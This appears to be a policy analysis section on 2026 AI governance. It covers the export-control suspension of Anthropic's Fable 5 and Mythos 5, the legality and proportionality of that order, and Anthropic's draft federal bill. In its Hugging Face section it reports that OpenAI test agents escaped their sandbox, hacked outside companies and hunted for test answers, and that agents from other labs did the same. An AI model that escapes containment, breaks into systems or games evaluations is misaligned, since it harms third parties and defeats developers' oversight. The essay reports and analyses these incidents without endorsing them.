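In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and gave it only to selected partners. On June 9 it released Fable 5, a version with additional safeguards, to the public. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 to all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The government had long used export controls on AI chips, but *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) points out that it had never before used them to control access to a model.

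The department did not explain the danger in its letter. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, later said that a trusted partner had shown officials how to bypass Fable's safeguards in a way that could help someone operate a cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic.

By contrast, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had seen only a narrow method, which turned up a few minor, known flaws that rival models could also find. It adds that if the government recalled every company's models on such grounds, nearly all new releases would halt.

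Officials lifted the order in two stages. On June 26 they let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 remained unavailable, according to Fortune (2026). On June 30 they removed the remaining controls, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day, after nineteen days without it. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. DW reports that the department kept the option to reimpose the restrictions.

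### Whether the order was an overreaction

Nobody had used Fable 5 in a known attack, so the order can only have been justified if it prevented one. Sacks and Anthropic disagree mostly about s in the formula for overreaction, C > p × s × H, where s is the share of the risk that the order removed. Withdrawing Fable removed much of the risk if the model gave attackers a new capability, but very little if they could do the same with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

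Suppose that losing the models for nineteen days cost users and the company $200 million, and that the feared cyberattack would have cost $10 billion. (Both figures are invented.) The order breaks even when the chance of such an attack in those nineteen days is C / (s × H):

| Share of the risk that the order removed | Calculation | Break-even chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 0.2 / (0.8 × 10) | 2.5 percent |
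| 5 percent | 0.2 / (0.05 × 10) | 40 percent |

A 40 percent chance of a major attack within three weeks is hard to believe, while 2.5 percent is high but not absurd if someone had just discovered how to unlock a dangerous tool. So the order was a clear overreaction if Anthropic was right about its rivals' models, but may have been defensible if Sacks was right about the method.

The public evidence favours Anthropic. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported the company's account in an open letter. Defenders also use these models to find and repair flaws, so switching them off may have left some systems less safe. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in the models, and outsiders still cannot check the government's evidence because the government has not published it.

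The order's breadth is easier to criticize than the decision to act. Officials let defenders use Mythos 5 again after two weeks, so they evidently thought a narrower restriction could work, and starting with one would have caused smaller losses. But they chose a measure they could reverse once they learned more. At the same daily rate, a year-long restriction would have caused about nineteen times the losses.

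Fear may not have been the only motive for the June order. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to allow their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. If the order was a punishment, it is weak evidence on whether fear of AI leads to heavy rules. But hostility to Anthropic is not a full explanation, because within two weeks the government had also asked OpenAI to hold back a model.

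### What remained after the order

The order was brief, but the practice behind it has lasted longer. On June 26 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and it released the model broadly only after officials approved that step in early July. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

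Ten days before the June order, Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to share their most advanced models with the government before release. Sharing was voluntary, and the order disclaimed any intention to create "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that companies can no longer treat the programme as optional after what happened to Anthropic. Agencies finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, and in mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not say which models it covered. That same month Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

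This is better evidence of regulatory creep than anything in the state laws, because it arose without a statute and has no clear end. The measured harm is still small. OpenAI waited about twelve days for approval, which is too short a delay to stall a technology.

Critics who disagree about how much regulation AI needs made similar complaints about how the government acted. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, objected that officials had published no criteria and given no notice. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, the civil-liberties advocates Noble and McSherry (2026) called the administration's approach haphazard at best. The Center for American Progress, which wants stronger federal rules, would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure and court review. Programmable Mutter's *What the Anthropic fight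 says about AI regulation* quotes the scholar Alondra Nelson, who had argued months earlier that the administration was rearranging AI regulation, "often by caprice", rather than removing it.

The legal basis was also doubtful, and at least one company sued. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet restricted access for foreigners from every country. People who use a model over the internet also never receive its weights, so it is unclear whether anything has been exported. Rozenshtein considered the authority plausible but pointed out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, because existing law had not traditionally covered it.

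The Atlantic Council proposes that the executive make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a widely used model. The executive would have to send the finding to Congress within 48 hours, and the suspension would expire after thirty days unless there was new evidence. The time limit would not have affected the June order, which officials lifted after eighteen days. The required finding would probably have prevented that order, since there was no ongoing harm to report. But it would also prevent an emergency order before a first attack, when one could do the most good. A standard based on the risk of imminent harm, with the evidence open to a judge, would avoid that problem.

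### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with the usual safeguards switched off. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and searched for the answers to the test.

The known harm was limited. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the agents downloaded four private collections of code. *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face and kept exploring* (Shivam) reports that the only customer content they reached was a set of solutions to the test. The agents also ran part of the operation from an environment belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. A human hacker who took as much would attract little attention outside the industry, but people took notice because the agents had coordinated the attack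 without human direction, which made a speculative risk seem more plausible.

Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI staff noticed by May 26, more than six weeks before the attack, that models under test were reaching the open internet. The company later conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. This supports the accident version's case for incident reporting, but only if companies have to report near misses. The May escape would probably not have qualified under California's SB 53, because it hurt nobody. An official who received a report in May also might not have understood its importance.

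After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta revealed that their own agents had hacked companies during tests that mistakenly gave the agents internet access. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Anthropic paused training in late July and built a tool to block its models' attempts to escape a test. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got past its network controls, and the company announced a wider pause covering its most capable models, according to the Associated Press. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal safety tests.

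Russell expected any chief executive who paused alone to lose his job. During these pauses, companies stopped part of their work for weeks and their chief executives kept their jobs. This doesn't refute him, because he was talking about stopping the race as a whole, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

### Government action by December 2026

The main responses, with the legal status of each, were as follows:

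| Date in 2026 | Response | Status | Connection with the incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 | US executive order on testing before release | Voluntary | Came before both |
| June 12 to 30 | US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding | Answered a feared capability |
| July | FRONTIER Act, a House bill | Proposed | Sponsors had published a draft on June 4 |
| Late July | Anthropic's training pause | Voluntary | Followed the escapes during tests |
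| August | European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models | Binding | Followed a timetable set in 2024 |
| August | OpenAI's two-week pause | Voluntary | Followed the Hugging Face attack |
| September | British parliamentary committee's call for a statutory AI body | Proposed | Mostly concerned other harms |
| Late September | OpenAI's wider pause | Voluntary | Followed another escape |
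| September 29 | White House accord with six technology companies | Voluntary | Followed the summer's incidents |
| September 30 | Confirmation of a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry into AI companies | Binding, under existing law | Inquiry began before OpenAI's disclosure |
| October | Anthropic's draft federal bill | Proposed | Company had promoted the ideas since June |
| By October | AI Kill Switch Act and a Senate draft on catastrophic risk | Proposed | Unclear |
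| Late 2026 | California's preparations to oversee independent verifiers of AI risk | Binding | Bills dated from 2025 |

None of the binding measures clearly began as a response to the Hugging Face attack. California legislators introduced SB 813, on bodies that verify AI safety, and AB 1405, on AI auditors, in early 2025, more than a year earlier. An official confirmed the FTC inquiry in September, but Axios reported that it was under way before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) shows that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had published a draft on model safety before the attack.

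The White House accord is the clearest new government step. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce the agreement in court. It resembles the inspections nuclear operators organized after Three Mile Island, except that those operators also answered to a regulator that could punish them.

The new measures from Washington, London and Brussels do not amount to a worldwide rush to strict laws. The US executive order explicitly states that it does not create mandatory licensing. In Europe, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in the same month as the attack, delayed the rules for high-risk systems. The British committee was responding to problems such as deepfakes and the misuse of biometric data, and the government can decline its recommendation. The government's own AI update that month listed no bill on frontier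 models.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that members of both American parties have suggested heavier measures, such as steep taxes on AI companies, a pause in frontier development and a cabinet-level department for AI. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees an appetite for heavy-handed rules among members of the Congress elected in November, but expects the threat of a presidential veto to favour light-touch legislation.

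The veto is a real obstacle to legislation, since overriding one takes two-thirds of both houses, but it restrains only Congress. The administration that Londono expects to block heavy rules imposed the most severe American restriction of 2026 without needing a vote in Congress.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the government keeps patching old laws written for other industries, and that each patch makes coherent regulation harder. They want Congress to create an expert agency that can require safety tests and also deal with privacy and competition. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. They are doubtful about this proposal because the stockbrokers' body works under a federal agency and nearly a century of securities law.

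The June order fits their diagnosis well, since officials had to stretch an export law to cover an online service. But their remedy covers much more than catastrophic risk, and a new agency with so many duties could take years to build. Someone who worries mainly about dangerous models might prefer a narrower law sooner.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge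 in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend a model on its own.

Under the bill, registered outside evaluators would assess the companies and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. The companies could pay these evaluators directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

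The thresholds in Anthropic's draft are typical of American bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that all current American bills define catastrophic risk as more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 uses nearly the same figures as the draft to determine which risks a company must plan for, whereas the draft uses them to determine when the government may stop a model. A high threshold weakens the second kind of rule more, because officials who cannot show that it has been met have to let the release go ahead.

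Mother Jones overstates the problem when it says the government could not regulate a model that threatened fewer people, since developers would still have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The complaint is fair if it refers only to blocking models. The reported test specifies the size of the harm but not its probability, so a model certain to cause $900 million of damage would fall below the threshold, while one with a small chance of causing $2 billion might exceed it.

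On the public evidence, neither event of 2026 would have met this test. Anthropic described the flaws behind the June order as minor, and the Hugging Face attack did far less than $1 billion of damage. A judge might have considered what the same agents could do next, but would have needed evidence that a catastrophe was imminent.

Safety advocates reacted angrily to the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, and says it would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. The blogger thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the policy researcher Charlie Bullock, who finds the draft fairly reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking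 and emergency shutdowns. Bullock suggests the weakness may have a respectable motive, since a president who disliked a particular company could easily abuse those powers.

The June order makes that motive credible. Anthropic said at the time that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process, and its draft would replace a secret letter with a court hearing. If the June order made lawmakers more reluctant to grant emergency powers, one excessive restriction could later lead to rules that are too weak.

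Sacks attacked the draft from the other direction. He warned that its lower threshold for frontier models could harm startups and cover much of Silicon Valley, according to the Russian article *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). This is Andreessen's old worry about established firms writing rules for their rivals. The draft partly justifies that worry, since wider coverage would burden smaller companies. But a company that mainly wanted to shut out competitors would have little reason to make its own models so hard to block, so protecting itself from the government seems the more likely aim.

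Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, soon promised that the company would narrow the draft bill's override of state laws, reconsider the risk thresholds and propose ways to stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluators. In his reply, which the same blogger reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he describes the draft as a translation of existing ideas for discussion, not as everything the company wants.

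### Why a few months are a weak test

The Hugging Face attack was visible but not grave, so the mild official response does not count against the accident version of the argument. The response fits the disaster-first version, since Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December. But that was less than five months after OpenAI's disclosure, and Congress rarely passes a major law that fast, even when it intends to. It passed Superfund, for example, two years after the Love Canal emergency.

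A rough calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose that Congress would have a 10 percent chance of passing a strict law within five months if a backlash were building, and a 2 percent chance if it were not. (These figures are invented too.) Someone who thought a backlash was as likely as not should, after seeing no strict law, put its probability at

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.98) ≈ 48 percent

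That is almost no change. The same reasoning would be much stronger after two years without a law, because a real backlash would have had time to produce one by then.

Even a strict law in 2026 would have had several possible causes, because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, companies were lobbying hard, and an election was approaching. Most of the responses also came from one country, whose president had strong views on AI before these events.

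Politicians would be better prepared for a serious accident now than they were in 2025. Balleisen lists several conditions that make a strong response to a crisis likely, including existing reform proposals, an identifiable culprit and a series of similar events. The United States now has all three, and the main condition missing is severe harm. If Congress doesn't pass the current bills by early January 2027, they will expire and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. If there has still been no serious accident and the new versions give the government much stronger powers to halt a model than the FRONTIER Act did in July, that would be evidence against the executive's forecast that only a disaster can make governments act.
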